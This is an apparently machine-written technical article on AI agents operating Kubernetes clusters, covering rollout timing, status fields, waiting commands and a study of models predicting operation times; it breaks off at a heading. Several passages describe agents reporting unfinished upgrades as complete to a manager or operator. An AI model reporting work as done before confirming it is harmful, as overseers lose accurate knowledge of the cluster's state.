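# AI Agents Operating Cluster Infrastructure: Acting Too Early, Acting on Old State and Checking Status at the Wrong Time

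## How AI agents operate a cluster, and why commands return before the work is done

A cluster is a group of machines that people manage as one system. It runs many programs at once and replaces those that fail. Human administrators and their scripts have long maintained clusters, and AI agents now do part of this work. An agent here is a language model that works in a loop, calling a tool, reading the result and choosing the next call.

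Many changes an agent makes to a cluster take time. The command that installs a new version of a program returns almost at once, but the installation may take seconds, minutes or, for a large upgrade, hours. An agent that assumes the installation is finished when the command returns can start a step that needs the new version before it is installed.

### Machines, pods and controllers

Kubernetes is the most widely used software for running containers on a cluster. A container holds a program together with the libraries and files it needs, so that it behaves the same way on every machine. Each container starts from a stored package called an image, whose name usually ends in a version. For example, nginx:1.16.1 is release 1.16.1 of the web server nginx. The smallest unit Kubernetes manages is the pod, which consists of one or more containers.

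According to Kubernetes' *Cluster Architecture*, a Kubernetes cluster has a control plane and a set of worker machines, called nodes, that run the pods. In the control plane, the API server receives requests to read or change the cluster, a data store named etcd keeps the cluster's records, and the scheduler picks a node for each new pod. A program called the kubelet runs on every node and makes sure that the node's pods are running.

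When somebody deletes a pod in Kubernetes, a replacement often appears. LearnKube's *How does the Kubernetes controller manager work?* uses this case to introduce the controller, a program in the cluster that keeps changing the actual state until it matches the requested state. The controller detects that a pod is missing and requests another. The API server only stores the request and notifies other components, and the scheduler only finds a place for the pod.

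Kubernetes' *Controllers* compares such a program to a thermostat. The dial setting is the requested state, the room temperature is the actual state, and the thermostat switches the heating on or off to bring the room closer to the setting. Turning the dial changes the setting at once, but the room temperature takes time to follow. Almost every Kubernetes object has a spec, where a user enters the requested state, and a status, where the system records the actual state. The Kubernetes documentation calls the whole object a "record of intent".

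Pods fail and new work arrives all the time, so controllers never stop working and a cluster may never reach a stable state. Kubernetes' designers don't consider this a problem as long as the controllers can keep making useful changes. Instability matters more to an agent, because other programs keep changing the cluster after the agent reads its state.

### How an agent gets in

An agent can access a cluster in the same ways as a human administrator. It can run kubectl, the standard command-line program, which turns a typed command into a request to the API server. It can also send such requests directly or go through a tool server built for language models. Red Hat, which sells the Kubernetes platform OpenShift, offers such a server as a technology preview. The server uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and tools.

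*KubeIntellect* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili and Bartolini, 2025) describes an experimental agent system from the University of Bologna that covers seven categories of operation. An agent can read lists of pods and their logs, create and modify objects, delete them, run commands inside a container, check permissions, scale or restart programs, and do more specialised jobs such as approving certificates.

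A request to list the pods is complete when it returns the list. A request to change the number of pods only updates a record, and the response confirms that update before the cluster adds or removes any pods.

### One command, from request to running version

The example that runs through Kubernetes' *Deployments* shows the whole course of such a change. Three pods run version 1.14.2 of nginx. A Deployment, the Kubernetes object that represents a program of this kind, holds the requested number of pods and the requested image. To move the program to version 1.16.1, an agent issues one line:

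`kubectl set image deployment/nginx-deployment nginx=nginx:1.16.1`

The reply is also one line:

`deployment.apps/nginx-deployment image updated`

When the reply arrives, the API server has checked the form of the request and stored the new image name, but the three pods still run the old version. The Deployment controller then finds that the actual state differs from the requested one and begins a rollout, the gradual replacement of a program's running pods with a new version. It requests one new pod. The scheduler picks a node, and the kubelet there starts the new container once the node has a copy of the image. When the new pod is up, the controller removes an old one and requests another new one.

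The replacement goes one pod at a time because of two default limits. At most 25% of the pods may be unavailable during a rollout, and the controller may create at most 25% more than the requested number. A quarter of three is 0.75. According to Kubernetes' *Update a Deployment Without Downtime*, the software rounds the first limit down and the second up, which gives no missing pods and one extra. The program therefore always has three working pods and never more than four in total, leaving aside old pods that are still shutting down. The sample event log in the Deployments page gives the timing:

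| Seconds after the first new pod was requested | Old-version pods requested | New-version pods requested |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | 3 |

So for about ten seconds, visitors to the site could reach either version. A small web server on an idle cluster is close to the best case. Programs with large images, slow starts or hundreds of pods take longer.

The Kubernetes documentation defines a rollout as complete when every pod of the Deployment has the latest requested version and is available, and no old pods are running. The reply to the command didn't show whether any of these conditions had been met.

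The gap is clearer when the agent makes a typing error, such as nginx:1.161, a version that does not exist. The API server still replies "image updated", because it does not check whether the image exists. The controller creates one new pod, which repeatedly tries to fetch the missing image. Because the limits require at least three working pods, the controller keeps the old ones running and creates no more new ones. The website stays up on the old version, so an agent that tested it by loading a page would find nothing wrong. By default, Kubernetes marks the rollout as stalled after ten minutes without progress but takes no further action. The person or program that issued the command has to decide whether to go back to the previous version.

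A cluster may therefore finish the work seconds after accepting a request, or never finish it. kubectl's replies hide this because they are in the past tense. It replies "scaled" to a request for ten pods and "rolled back" to a request to return to an earlier version. At that point, the record in the data store has changed, but the work on the machines has barely begun.

In most coding tasks, a command returns only when its work is done. A test command returns after the last test has ended, and its exit code shows whether the tests passed. When an agent edits a file, the new text is in place as soon as the tool responds, and it stays there until somebody edits it again. There are exceptions, such as a server started in the background or a build that runs on another machine. An agent that assumed the nginx command had finished its work when it returned would be wrong for ten seconds with the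 correct version number, and indefinitely with the mistyped one.

### Four errors

The gap between acceptance and completion gives rise to four errors, and the nginx command can illustrate them all.

1. A premature action is a step that the agent takes before an earlier operation on which it depends has finished. Two seconds into the rollout, the agent deletes a configuration file that only version 1.14.2 reads, while two pods of that version are still serving visitors.

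2. A misread status is a correct reading from which the agent draws the wrong conclusion, usually that unfinished work has finished or has failed. The agent queries the Deployment's image, gets nginx:1.16.1 and reports the upgrade as complete, although that field holds the requested version.

3. Stale state is information that was true when the agent read it but may no longer be true when the agent uses it. The agent notes that the program runs version 1.14.2, a colleague then moves it to 1.17.0, and the agent's command takes it back down to 1.16.1.

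4. A mistimed check or stop is a status check (a read that asks whether an operation has finished, failed or is still running) at a moment when the answer is of little use, or an end to the agent's session while the work is still going on. One second after the mistyped command, the agent sees three healthy pods and a fourth starting, signs off, and leaves the rollout stuck with nobody watching.

The misread status in the second example is an easy mistake to make. After the update command, the Kubernetes guide to updates gives a query for the image field as the way to verify that the image was updated. That query confirms only that the request went through. The guide's next step, a command that follows the rollout, shows whether the pods have been updated.

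An agent that misreads an unfinished change as complete will often go on to act too early, with full confidence, and the session record will show that it checked first. An agent can also misread an unfinished change as a failure. If it sees one new pod out of three and concludes that the upgrade has failed, it may undo a change that needed five more seconds.

### Why an agent is not a script

A conventional release script handles the nginx case well. It changes the image, runs `kubectl rollout status` to wait until the rollout completes or exceeds its deadline, and continues only if the exit code is zero. An engineer wrote that wait into the script in advance, so every run repeats it. Kubernetes' own controllers also follow logic that a developer wrote beforehand, so they cannot choose a new kind of next action, as Fussell (2026) observes in *The Kubernetes Control Loop Changed the Question*.

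An agent chooses its next step after each result. In kubectl-ai, a command-line agent from Google, the model picks which tool to call and what to do with the output. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early research design, built at Microsoft and Nanjing University, that splits this loop between two modules. A planner writes steps, often as kubectl commands, and an executor runs them and returns the results. The planner then judges whether the results meet the goal and, if not, starts another round. After an image change, the first result is the acknowledgement of the command, and a planner that accepts it as proof that the goal has been met will end the loop too soon.

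The same design also has a manager above the individual agents. Given a broad goal, such as keeping a website's response time under a limit, the manager divides it into sub-tasks, assigns each to the agent in charge of one component, and uses the agents' reports to plan the next steps. An agent that reports success as soon as the cluster accepts its command would pass its error to the manager, which can see even less of the pods' state than the agent can.

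An agent has to choose to wait. The model computes only when the loop gives it a new result, so to wait it must call a tool that pauses, call one that returns only when the operation is over, or check again later. The loop doesn't require any of these, so the agent can follow a rollout to the end in one run and, in another run of the same request, read "image updated" and move on. In some systems, such as KubeIntellect, the model also writes a new Python tool when no existing one fits a request, and the system tests it in an isolated environment before adding it to the collection. The model then also decides whether that tool waits.

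This freedom lets an agent correct the mistyped version. It can read the message about the missing image, look up the right version and fix the command, whereas the release script stops with an error and leaves the rest to a person. But anyone who uses an agent for this needs another way to get the script's reliable wait.

### What operations agents do in late 2026

Vendors and open-source projects offer agents for diagnosis, repair and upgrade planning. Red Hat's OpenShift 5, released in November 2026, includes all three. Its assistant, Lightspeed, used to answer questions in a chat window but now investigates problems in the cluster, reasons through possible causes and proposes remedies, according to Gillin (2026) in *Red Hat adds agentic AI operations, stronger security in OpenShift 5*. Administrators decide whether to run the proposed actions. Gordeeva (2026), in *Configure Red Hat OpenShift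 Lightspeed autonomous agents*, describes how to set up agents that start troubleshooting when an alert fires, without waiting for a request, by inspecting the cluster's resources and reading its logs.

For upgrades, the agent prepares the plan. A single cluster may run hundreds of applications, each with its own requirements, and OpenShift 5 checks them for conflicts before an update begins. *AI operations expand to Kubernetes upgrades as teams shrink* (Faye, 2026) reports an interview with Ju Lim, a product manager at Red Hat, who said that some customers spend weeks or months on this planning. Lim claims that one click now produces the plan with its risk analysis. A plan changes nothing in the cluster, so the timing problem does not arise until somebody carries out the plan.

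Red Hat is similarly cautious in its planning ticket for agent features. In the first phase, all actions are read-only, and agents may change things only once there are enough guardrails or a person in the loop. Other companies may have different rules.

Open-source tools range more widely. Guillaume Billey, a web developer, tried three of them on a demonstration shop of twelve small services that Billey had broken in five ways, one of them a bad image version like the one above. In Billey, in *Can An AI Agent Debug Kubernetes?*, the three tools have quite different powers:

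- k8sgpt runs a fixed set of checks and uses a language model only to explain what they find. An extension in early development can also repair faults automatically, which Billey did not try.
- kubectl-ai explores the cluster by itself. Billey kept it from making changes with a sentence in the prompt.
- kagent runs inside the cluster. It proposed a fix for each fault and applied the fixes after Billey had approved them.

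Billey would not put kagent on a client's cluster, even in read-only form, and neither would the client. This is one developer's judgement, but it suggests that giving an agent access still depends as much on trust as on features. An instruction in a prompt limits an agent only if the model follows it, so it is a weaker safeguard than KubeIntellect's, which refuses privileged actions to any user whose account has read-only access, whatever the model proposes.

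Human approval is the most common safeguard among these products, but it does little to prevent timing errors. A person approves a command before it runs, so approval doesn't ensure that the rollout completes or that the agent waits to find out. The cluster can also change while the agent waits for approval. If kagent proposes a fix at 9:00 and its user approves it at 9:30, the fix is based on what the agent read at 9:00.

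## What a cluster's status fields say about unfinished work

After a change, an agent can track progress only by reading the status the cluster keeps for each object. Kubernetes keeps separate status fields for containers, pods and the Deployment that owns the pods. These fields change at different times, and several have the same value during a rollout as after it.

### Phases, conditions and events

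The coarsest field is the pod's phase. Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle* gives it five possible values:

- Pending: the cluster has accepted the pod, but at least one container is not ready to run.
- Running: the pod has a machine and all its containers exist, with at least one of them running, starting or restarting.
- Succeeded: every container has ended without an error and none will restart.
- Failed: every container has ended, at least one of them with an error, and none will restart.
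- Unknown: the control plane cannot obtain the pod's state, usually because it has lost contact with the machine.

A pod whose program crashes every few seconds is in the phase Running, because that phase includes pods with a restarting container. Deployments always restart their containers, so an agent that waits for the phase Failed before reporting the crash may wait forever.

The STATUS column in kubectl's pod list is easy to confuse with the pod's phase. The column can show CrashLoopBackOff for a pod that keeps crashing and Terminating for a pod being deleted, but neither is a phase. Two agents checking the same pod at the same moment can therefore read different words if one uses the list and the other reads the phase in the raw record.

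Conditions are more exact. Each is a named statement, such as PodScheduled, with the value True, False or Unknown and the time of its last change. PodScheduled becomes True when Kubernetes has assigned the pod to a machine, PodReadyToStartContainers when the pod's storage and network are set up, and Ready when the pod can take requests. Ready usually depends on a readiness probe, a test that the program's developers define and the kubelet repeats while the container runs. If the probe fails, Kubernetes stops sending requests to the pod but leaves it running. Without a probe, a container counts as ready as soon as it runs.

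The scheduler, the kubelet and the controllers also write events, which are short messages with a time and a reason. `kubectl describe pod` prints a pod's conditions, container states and recent events together. Clusters discard events after an hour by default, so an empty list in the morning does not mean that nothing happened overnight.

### Four meanings of "Pending"

A pod in the phase Pending may be in any of four situations, and `kubectl describe pod` separates most of them:

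- **Waiting for a machine.** PodScheduled is False, and the scheduler's message gives a reason such as "Insufficient memory". The pod can start when other pods leave or somebody adds a machine.
- **Waiting for storage.** PodScheduled is True and PodReadyToStartContainers is False. The events name the disk that the machine could not attach, or show that the network is the cause instead. If the disk does not exist yet, the pod may have to wait for it before it even gets a machine, and then the scheduler's message mentions the disk.
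- **Downloading an image.** Both conditions are True, and the latest event records the start of a download.
- **Unable ever to start.** The pod needs more memory than any machine has, or it names an image or a configuration file that does not exist.

A pod that will never start can look like one that only needs more time, so the agent has to compare the pod with something outside it. The scheduler writes "Insufficient memory" both when the machines are full for the moment and when the pod is too large for any of them. The agent can tell which by comparing the pod's memory request with each machine's total capacity. ImagePullBackOff means that an image download has failed and Kubernetes is waiting before it tries again. The cause can be a wrong image name or a short outage at the image store. Kubernetes' *Debug Pods* recommends checking the name, checking that somebody has uploaded the image,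 and trying the download by hand. Because Kubernetes keeps retrying, even a pod whose image is missing will start if somebody uploads the image.

The official Kubernetes pages use "Pending" inconsistently. *Debug Pods* says a pod stuck in Pending is one the scheduler cannot place, and it covers failed image downloads under a separate heading, Waiting. *Pod Lifecycle* includes the image download in Pending. An agent that follows the troubleshooting page but reads the phase field could look for a shortage of machines while the image is still downloading.

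### Slow or stuck

A single status read seldom shows whether an operation is slow or stuck. If a later read shows that a count has changed, such as the number of updated pods, the operation is probably just slow. Image downloads have no such count, because the events record only when a download starts and how it ends.

NVIDIA's *AI Agent Debugging Guide for AIPerf on Kubernetes* gives explicit rules for agents working with AIPerf, a tool that measures the speed of AI model servers. Under these rules, an agent should investigate a benchmark job that stays in Pending for more than about 60 seconds or in Initializing for more than about 120 seconds, and a running job if one of its pods has restarted more than three times. These limits suit one product, and the next section covers how to choose a waiting time in general. The guide's rule for the reason ContainerCreating is too simple even for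 AIPerf. It explains the reason as a normal image download and advises the agent to wait, but a pod whose disk cannot attach shows the same reason, and waiting may not help it.

The restart back-off makes a crashing program's status hard to interpret. Kubernetes restarts a container immediately after its first crash, then waits 10 seconds before the next attempt, then 20, 40 and so on, up to 300 seconds. The delay resets after the container has run for ten minutes without trouble. Suppose a program crashes immediately each time because its database is down. The restarts come about 0, 10, 30, 70, 150 and 310 seconds after the first crash, and the next is due at 610. An agent repairs the database at second 320 and checks the pod ten seconds later. It sees CrashLoopBackOff and concludes that the repair failed, although the program has not run since the repair. The container's record includes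 the time when the last attempt ended. If that time is earlier than the repair, the status cannot show whether the repair worked.

Deleting a pod also takes time. Kubernetes signals the program to stop and gives it a grace period, 30 seconds by default, to finish open work before killing it. If the kubelet restarts during the wait, the full period begins again. So a pod that shows Terminating for 40 seconds is not necessarily faulty. One that shows it for much longer may have a finalizer, a mark that blocks deletion until some program removes it.

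An agent may force the deletion instead of waiting. Kubernetes then removes the pod's record at once, without waiting for the machine to confirm that the program has stopped, and warns that the program "may continue to run on the cluster indefinitely". The pod no longer appears in the next list, so the agent has lost its easiest way of finding out whether the program is still running. If the program is a database, its replacement may start while the old copy is still writing data.

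Some operations never finish because the controller itself has a fault. *Acto* (Gu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that tests operators, which are controllers written for one particular application. In one test, the tool reduced ZooKeeper, a coordination service, from five pods to three and then back to five. The operator had deleted two pods but kept their disks, so the new pods reused those disks, found outdated membership lists on them and crashed repeatedly. Every later request to change the number of pods hung. The tool found 56 new bugs in eleven popular operators, with at least one in each. An agent waiting on an operator therefore needs a point at which it stops waiting and investigates.

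### Generation and observedGeneration

Kubernetes gives each object a generation number, which rises by one whenever somebody changes the spec, the object's requested state. When a controller writes the object's status, it also records observedGeneration, the generation it had read by then.

Suppose a Deployment with three pods of nginx 1.14.2 is at generation 7 and has finished its last rollout. An agent requests version 1.16.1, and the API server stores the request as generation 8. The agent reads the record a few milliseconds later:

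```
generation: 8
observedGeneration: 7
updatedReplicas: 3
availableReplicas: 3
```

A replica is one copy of the pod. The controller wrote the two counts for generation 7, when "updated" meant version 1.14.2, so the three updated, working copies in the record are of the old version. No pod with the new version exists yet. An agent that ignores observedGeneration will wrongly report that three copies of the new version are working.

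While observedGeneration is lower than generation, the agent should draw no conclusion from the rest of the status. Individual conditions can also have their own observedGeneration. In the example in Kubernetes' *Condition*, a condition at 9 is out of date because the object is at generation 12. According to kpt's *CRD Status Convention*, written for a tool that manages configuration files, an object with no conditions may be finished or newly created, and observedGeneration distinguishes the two cases.

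When `observedGeneration` equals `metadata.generation`, it shows only that the controller has seen the change. Kubernetes' *KEP-5067*, the design document that brought `observedGeneration` to pods, states that the kubelet copies the generation number when it takes up a new spec, before it carries out the change. At that moment, the container image in the pod's status can still belong to the previous generation.

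A Deployment's conditions can remain out of date for a few moments even after its observedGeneration matches its generation. *Deployment rollout status not reliable when using status.conditions* (sicavz, 2024) includes a log from a Deployment whose previous rollout had timed out. After a new image was requested, observedGeneration moved from 1 to 2 within four milliseconds, but the condition that recorded the old timeout was still there. The developer's program read it as a failure of the new rollout, which had not begun. Reading the status again a few seconds later would have corrected the error. Kubernetes' maintainers accepted the report as a bug. Another participant could reproduce it only when the cluster still had a record of the requested version from an earlier rollout. A rollback after a failed upgrade fits that description, so an agent that checks the status immediately after a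 rollback is at particular risk.

### A rollout, second by second

The upgrade from 1.14.2 to 1.16.1 takes about ten seconds with the timings from the previous section's nginx example. The table adds what the Deployment's status would show during the upgrade. The three counts are updated pods, all pods except those shutting down, and available pods.

| Second | observedGeneration | Updated / all / available | A hasty reader concludes | What is true |
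|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 3 / 3 / 3 | The upgrade is complete | The controller has not seen the request |
| 1 | 8 | 1 / 4 / 3 | Three pods are available, so the new version works | The old version serves every visitor, and one new pod is starting |
| 3 | 8 | 2 / 4 / 3 | One pod is unavailable, so the upgrade is failing | One new pod works and another is starting, as it should |
| 6 | 8 | 3 / 4 / 3 | Three updated and three available, so the upgrade is complete | One of the available pods is old, and the third new pod is still starting |
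| 11 | 8 | 3 / 3 / 3 | Nothing of the old version is running | The rollout is complete, but the last old pod may take until second 40 to shut down |

The counts at seconds 0 and 11 are identical, and only observedGeneration differs. At second 6, an agent has to notice that there are four pods in total. Other fields don't help, because the READY column in kubectl's list of Deployments shows 3/3 in every row and the Available and Progressing conditions are True throughout.

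The name Progressing is misleading, because the condition stays True after the rollout has finished. Its reason field changes from ReplicaSetUpdated to NewReplicaSetAvailable when the rollout is complete. If the new pods crash an hour later, Progressing does not change, and the crash can show only in Available and in the pods themselves.

### When the deadline passes

With the mistyped version 1.161, the status reaches the row for second 1 and stops changing. In Kubernetes' sample output for this case, the Deployment has four pods, of which one is updated and three are available, and both conditions are True. The fault shows only in the list of pods, where the new pod's status is ImagePullBackOff.

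When the default ten-minute deadline passes, the controller sets Progressing to False with the reason ProgressDeadlineExceeded. The spec doesn't change. It still lists version 1.161, so the controller keeps trying to roll it out. To undo the rollout, someone has to change the spec, for example with `kubectl rollout undo`. Until then the old pods keep running, which an agent could easily mistake for an automatic rollback.

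If somebody uploads an image named 1.161 15 minutes later, the new pod can start and the rollout can finish, perhaps after everyone has forgotten about it. The Kubernetes documentation describes a similar recovery for a Deployment that had run out of quota. Once enough quota was available, the rollout could complete and Progressing would return to True.

The deadline limits the time since the last progress, not the length of the whole rollout. A rollout that brings up one new pod every five minutes never reaches it, even if the whole job takes a day. A healthy program that needs twelve minutes to start passes the default deadline, and an agent that rolls back at that moment discards an upgrade that would have worked two minutes later. An administrator can pause a Deployment to collect several changes into one rollout, and the controller does not check the deadline during the pause.

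### What the waiting commands test

`kubectl rollout status` avoids every trap in the table except the last. For a Deployment, the command's source code, from Kubernetes (2016), makes these tests in order:

1. The controller has observed the latest generation.
2. The rollout has not passed its progress deadline. If it has, the command ends with an error.
3. The number of updated pods has reached the requested number.
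4. No old pods remain, apart from those already shutting down.
5. All the updated pods are available.

The command is still waiting for the first test at second 0 and for the fourth at second 6. The second test relies on the same condition that misled sicavz's program, so a check right after a rollback could presumably end with a false error here too.

The command can also wait for the wrong rollout, or for too long. According to Kubernetes' *kubectl rollout status*, it follows the latest rollout, so if a colleague starts another one in the meantime, the success it reports is for the colleague's rollout. The `--revision` option pins it to one rollout and makes it abort if another takes over. By default, the command has no time limit. On a paused Deployment with a new image, it would report "0 out of 3 new replicas have been updated" until somebody interrupts it. It can also wait indefinitely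 on a stuck DaemonSet, which runs one pod on each machine, or a stuck StatefulSet, which gives each pod a fixed name and often its own disk, because the code doesn't check a deadline for either. An agent should therefore always set `--timeout`.

`kubectl wait` is more general and easier to misuse. It waits until a condition or field has a chosen value, and Kubernetes' *kubectl wait* gives a default limit of 30 seconds. After that, the command ends with an error, which means only that the value did not appear in time. If a pod needs 40 seconds to download its image, the command ends with that error and the pod is working ten seconds later.

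The choice of what to wait for matters even more. The code for `kubectl wait`, from Kubernetes (2018), rejects a status whose observedGeneration is behind when an agent waits for a condition, but not when it waits for a field by its path. Waiting for availableReplicas to equal 3 would succeed at second 0 of the table, because the field still holds the old version's count. Waiting for the condition Available would succeed by second 1, because the old pods are available, and it would succeed just as quickly for the version that doesn't exist. `kubectl rollout status` is therefore the right command for a rollout, while `kubectl wait` works well for waiting until a single pod becomes ready or disappears.

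### Ready pods and a working service

Neither command sends a request to the program itself. A pod is Ready if its probe succeeds, but the probe may load only a simple test page while the checkout page returns errors. By default, a pod counts as available the moment it is ready, so a program that crashes after 20 seconds can pass every test above. Setting minReadySeconds to 30 would catch that crash, because a new pod would have to stay ready for 30 seconds before it counted as available.

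The fault can also lie between the visitor and the pod. In Kubernetes, an object called a Service gives a group of pods one address and finds them by their labels. If the labels don't match the ones the Service looks for, even healthy pods receive no visitors. *Debug Pods* recommends checking that the Service lists as many pod addresses as there should be pods. It also warns that Kubernetes may silently ignore a misspelled setting, such as "commnd" for "command". The pod then runs without the instruction its author wrote.

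A controller's record of its own work can also be wrong. Gu and colleagues found an operator that left a networking component running after a user had switched it off. Their tool detected the fault by comparing the cluster with a fresh one that had received the same final request. An agent can rarely set up a second cluster for comparison, but it can test the intended effect directly, for example by requesting the checkout page or checking whether the component is still running.

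A successful request is not enough either, because the website keeps working on the old version when the upgrade is stuck, as the previous section showed. The agent should confirm that the rollout has finished, then send the service a request and check that the reply is correct.

Metrics and alerts are a poor substitute for that request because they lag behind the system. A monitoring program collects figures at intervals, often averages them over several minutes, and usually raises an alert only when a problem has lasted for some time. If it collects every 30 seconds and requires five minutes of errors, a fault that begins at second 12 cannot raise an alert before second 312. An agent that finds no alerts at second 20 has learned almost nothing about its change. Averages also stay high for a while after a repair. A standard alert covers Deployments whose generation and observedGeneration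 differ, and Prometheus Operator's *Kube Deployment Generation Mismatch* advises whoever receives it to check the rollout's history and status, then the pods. An agent can make all these reads without waiting for the alert, though any of them may return old data if it passes through a cache, as a later section discusses.

All the reads in the last column below leave the cluster's objects as they are.

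| Status | Possible meanings | Next safe read |
|---|---|---|
| Command accepted ("image updated") | Work not begun, under way, or impossible | `kubectl rollout status` with a time limit |
| observedGeneration below generation | The status belongs to an earlier request | The same record again, a few seconds later |
| Phase Pending | Waiting for a machine or storage, downloading, or unable to start | `kubectl describe pod`, then the machines' capacity or the image name |
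| ImagePullBackOff | Wrong image name, missing permission, or a short outage | The error text in the pod's events |
| Phase Running | Working, starting, or crashing repeatedly | The Ready condition and the number of restarts |
| CrashLoopBackOff | Still broken, or repaired and waiting for the next attempt | The time of the last crash, and the log from it |
| Terminating | Normal shutdown, or a blocked deletion | The deletion time and any finalizers |
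| Pod missing after a forced deletion | Stopped, or still running unseen | The processes on the machine itself |
| Available is True | New version works, or only the old one does | The counts of updated and old pods |
| Progressing is True | Under way, stuck for less than the deadline, or complete | The condition's reason, then the new pods |
| ProgressDeadlineExceeded | Stuck, or slower than the deadline allows | The new pods' events |
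| "Successfully rolled out" | Working service, or ready pods that return errors | A real request to the service |

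## Predicting how long an operation will take

An agent that knows which status to read still has to choose when to read it. In the nginx upgrade, an agent that checks at second 3 sees a healthy rollout still in progress and has to check again. If it first checks at second 60, it gets the final answer about 50 seconds later than necessary. If the agent could predict the completion time, meaning the time from issuing a command until its effect is in place, it could sleep for that long and check once.

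*Learning to Wait* (She, Zhang and colleagues, December 2025) tested whether language models can predict how long an operation will take. The study used real Kubernetes commands on a simulated cluster.

### The experiment

| Task | Command | Mean completion time |
|---|---|---|
| Image update | `kubectl set image deployment/webapp-frontend new-container=nginx:1.23.4` | 35 s |
| Service restart | `kubectl rollout restart statefulset/prometheus-db` | 45 s |
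| Cluster scale-up | `kubectl scale statefulset/etcd-cluster --replicas=5` | 55 s |

In each episode, the agent learns that it has just issued one of these commands. The simulation draws a random completion time around the mean, and the agent has to find out when that time has passed. Its two tools are `time.sleep(t)`, which pauses for t seconds, and `check()`, which returns PENDING or DONE. The episode ends when `check()` returns DONE. The agent gets no other information about progress, such as a count of finished pods.

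The researchers set the mean durations by reasoning about the work involved. An image update involves little work because the machine may already hold part of the image, a restart has to replace pods in order, and a scale-up also has to create disks and add new members to the etcd group. Model estimates that match these means therefore match the researchers' judgement, which may differ from the timing of any real cluster.

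The three tasks are mixed to keep the agent from learning one waiting time for all of them. After each episode, a new line in the prompt records the command, how long the agent slept and how many checks it made. The model's weights don't change, so any improvement has to come from reading this history (in-context learning).

An agent's history does not show exactly how long a task took. If the agent sleeps for 90 seconds and then finds the task done, it learns only that the task took at most 90 seconds. To learn more, it has to wait less next time, and it can find out that a wait is too short only by checking before the task is done.

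### The regret score

She and colleagues grade each episode with a regret score, where lower is better:

Regret = N_check × exp((T_confirm − T_true) / T_true)

N_check is the number of checks, T_true the moment the task finishes, and T_confirm the moment the agent sees DONE. The best possible score is 1, for a single check at exactly the right moment. Suppose a restart takes 45 seconds:

| Checks at second | Calculation | Score |
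|---|---|---|
| 45 | 1 × exp(0) | 1.00 |
| 60 | 1 × exp(15/45) | 1.40 |
| 40 and 46 | 2 × exp(1/45) | 2.04 |
| 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 | 5 × exp(5/45) | 5.59 |

The agent that checks at 40 and 46 seconds gets the result 14 seconds sooner than the one that checks at 60, but it scores worse because lower scores are better and a second check doubles the score. Confirming late by a fraction x of the operation's duration multiplies the score by exp(x), which equals 2 when x = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. A second check therefore raises the score as much as confirming 69% late, which is 31 seconds for this restart.

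The delay counts in proportion to the length of the task. For an upgrade that takes an hour, one extra status check counts as much as noticing 42 minutes late that the upgrade has finished, and few administrators would wait that long to avoid one check. Waiting with `kubectl rollout status` would score close to 1 on any of these tasks, but the simulation has no equivalent command.

The researchers warn the agent in the prompt that checking too early will cause "serious accidents". In the simulation, an early check returns PENDING, the agent can wait longer, and the score counts one more check. A status check on a live cluster also only reads the system's state. Accidents come from acting too early, which a later section covers, and the experiment gives the agent no follow-up action. A low regret score is therefore evidence that the agent waits efficiently, but it does not measure how much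 damage the agent might do.

### How much completion times vary

The random completion times follow a Gamma distribution, which describes the total length of several random stages in a row. She and her colleagues chose it because a cluster operation also consists of stages, such as stopping old pods, fetching an image and starting containers. They set the distribution's shape to 20, which is equivalent to 20 independent stages whose lengths are exponentially distributed with mean μ/20, where μ is the mean length of the whole task.

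The standard deviation of an exponential stage equals its mean, so its variance is (μ/20)². The variances of independent stages add up:

Variance = 20 × (μ/20)² = μ²/20

Standard deviation = μ/√20 ≈ 0.22 μ

The stage picture also gives the chance that a task is still unfinished at time t. If stages kept following one another without end, an average of λ = 20t/μ of them would finish by then, and their number would follow a Poisson distribution. The task is unfinished if that number is 19 or less:

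P(T > t) = sum over k from 0 to 19 of e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

For a restart with a 60-second wait, λ is 26.7 and the chance is 7.7%. The last column below gives the wait needed for a 95% chance that the task is done.

| Task | Mean | Standard deviation | Unfinished after 60 s | 95% done after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image update | 35 s | 7.8 s | 0.3% | 49 s |
| Service restart | 45 s | 10.1 s | 7.7% | 63 s |
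| Cluster scale-up | 55 s | 12.3 s | 32% | 77 s |

A fixed wait of 60 seconds is nearly always enough for an image update but too short for about one scale-up in three. Operations may have outlasted the wait less often in the experiment, because the researchers also kept completion times within limits. They probably mistook the largest of the three mean times for the maximum, which they give as about 55 seconds. The mean for the scale-up is also 55 seconds, and the mean can equal the maximum only if every scale-up takes exactly the same time. The paper's appendix also includes a scale-up that was apparently still pending after a wait of 60 seconds.

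A shape of 20 makes the tasks fairly predictable. If a restart had four equal stages instead of twenty, its standard deviation would be half its mean, and the chance of it taking more than 60 seconds would rise from 7.7% to 22%. Every simulated task also finishes, so an agent that has practised only on these tasks has never dealt with one that doesn't, such as the update to nginx:1.161.

### Results over twelve episodes

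The study compared four models that were current at the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 began with long waits and shortened them from episode to episode, which improved their scores. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored well from the beginning and changed little. Qwen3-Next-80B, a mid-sized model with public weights, slept for 60 seconds every time and scored competitively. She and colleagues conclude that models can learn awareness of time.

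The prompt weakens this conclusion because it supplies the strategy. The instructions are to start with a cautious guess, since "a long wait is better than failing", and then to wait slightly less than the last successful time, for example 10 to 20% less. The falling waits of Gemini and Claude match these instructions. A short script that starts at 120 seconds and cuts the wait by 15% after each success would produce a similar curve.

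Qwen's result supports the same conclusion. If each task takes exactly its mean time, a single check at 60 seconds scores 2.04 on the image update, 1.40 on the restart and 1.10 on the scale-up, an average of 1.51. The researchers rightly call this a rigid rule that would fail elsewhere. But an experiment in which a fixed check time does well cannot show much about the value of adapting. The study does not include a comparison with a running average for each command, which would have been more informative.

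GPT-5.1's result is harder to explain away because the model came close to the simulated times from the start, even though the prompt advised a long first wait. It probably drew on general knowledge of such commands, as the researchers suggest. But the mean times in their simulation come from the same kind of knowledge, so a trial on a real cluster would be a much better test.

### One model's reasoning over 24 episodes

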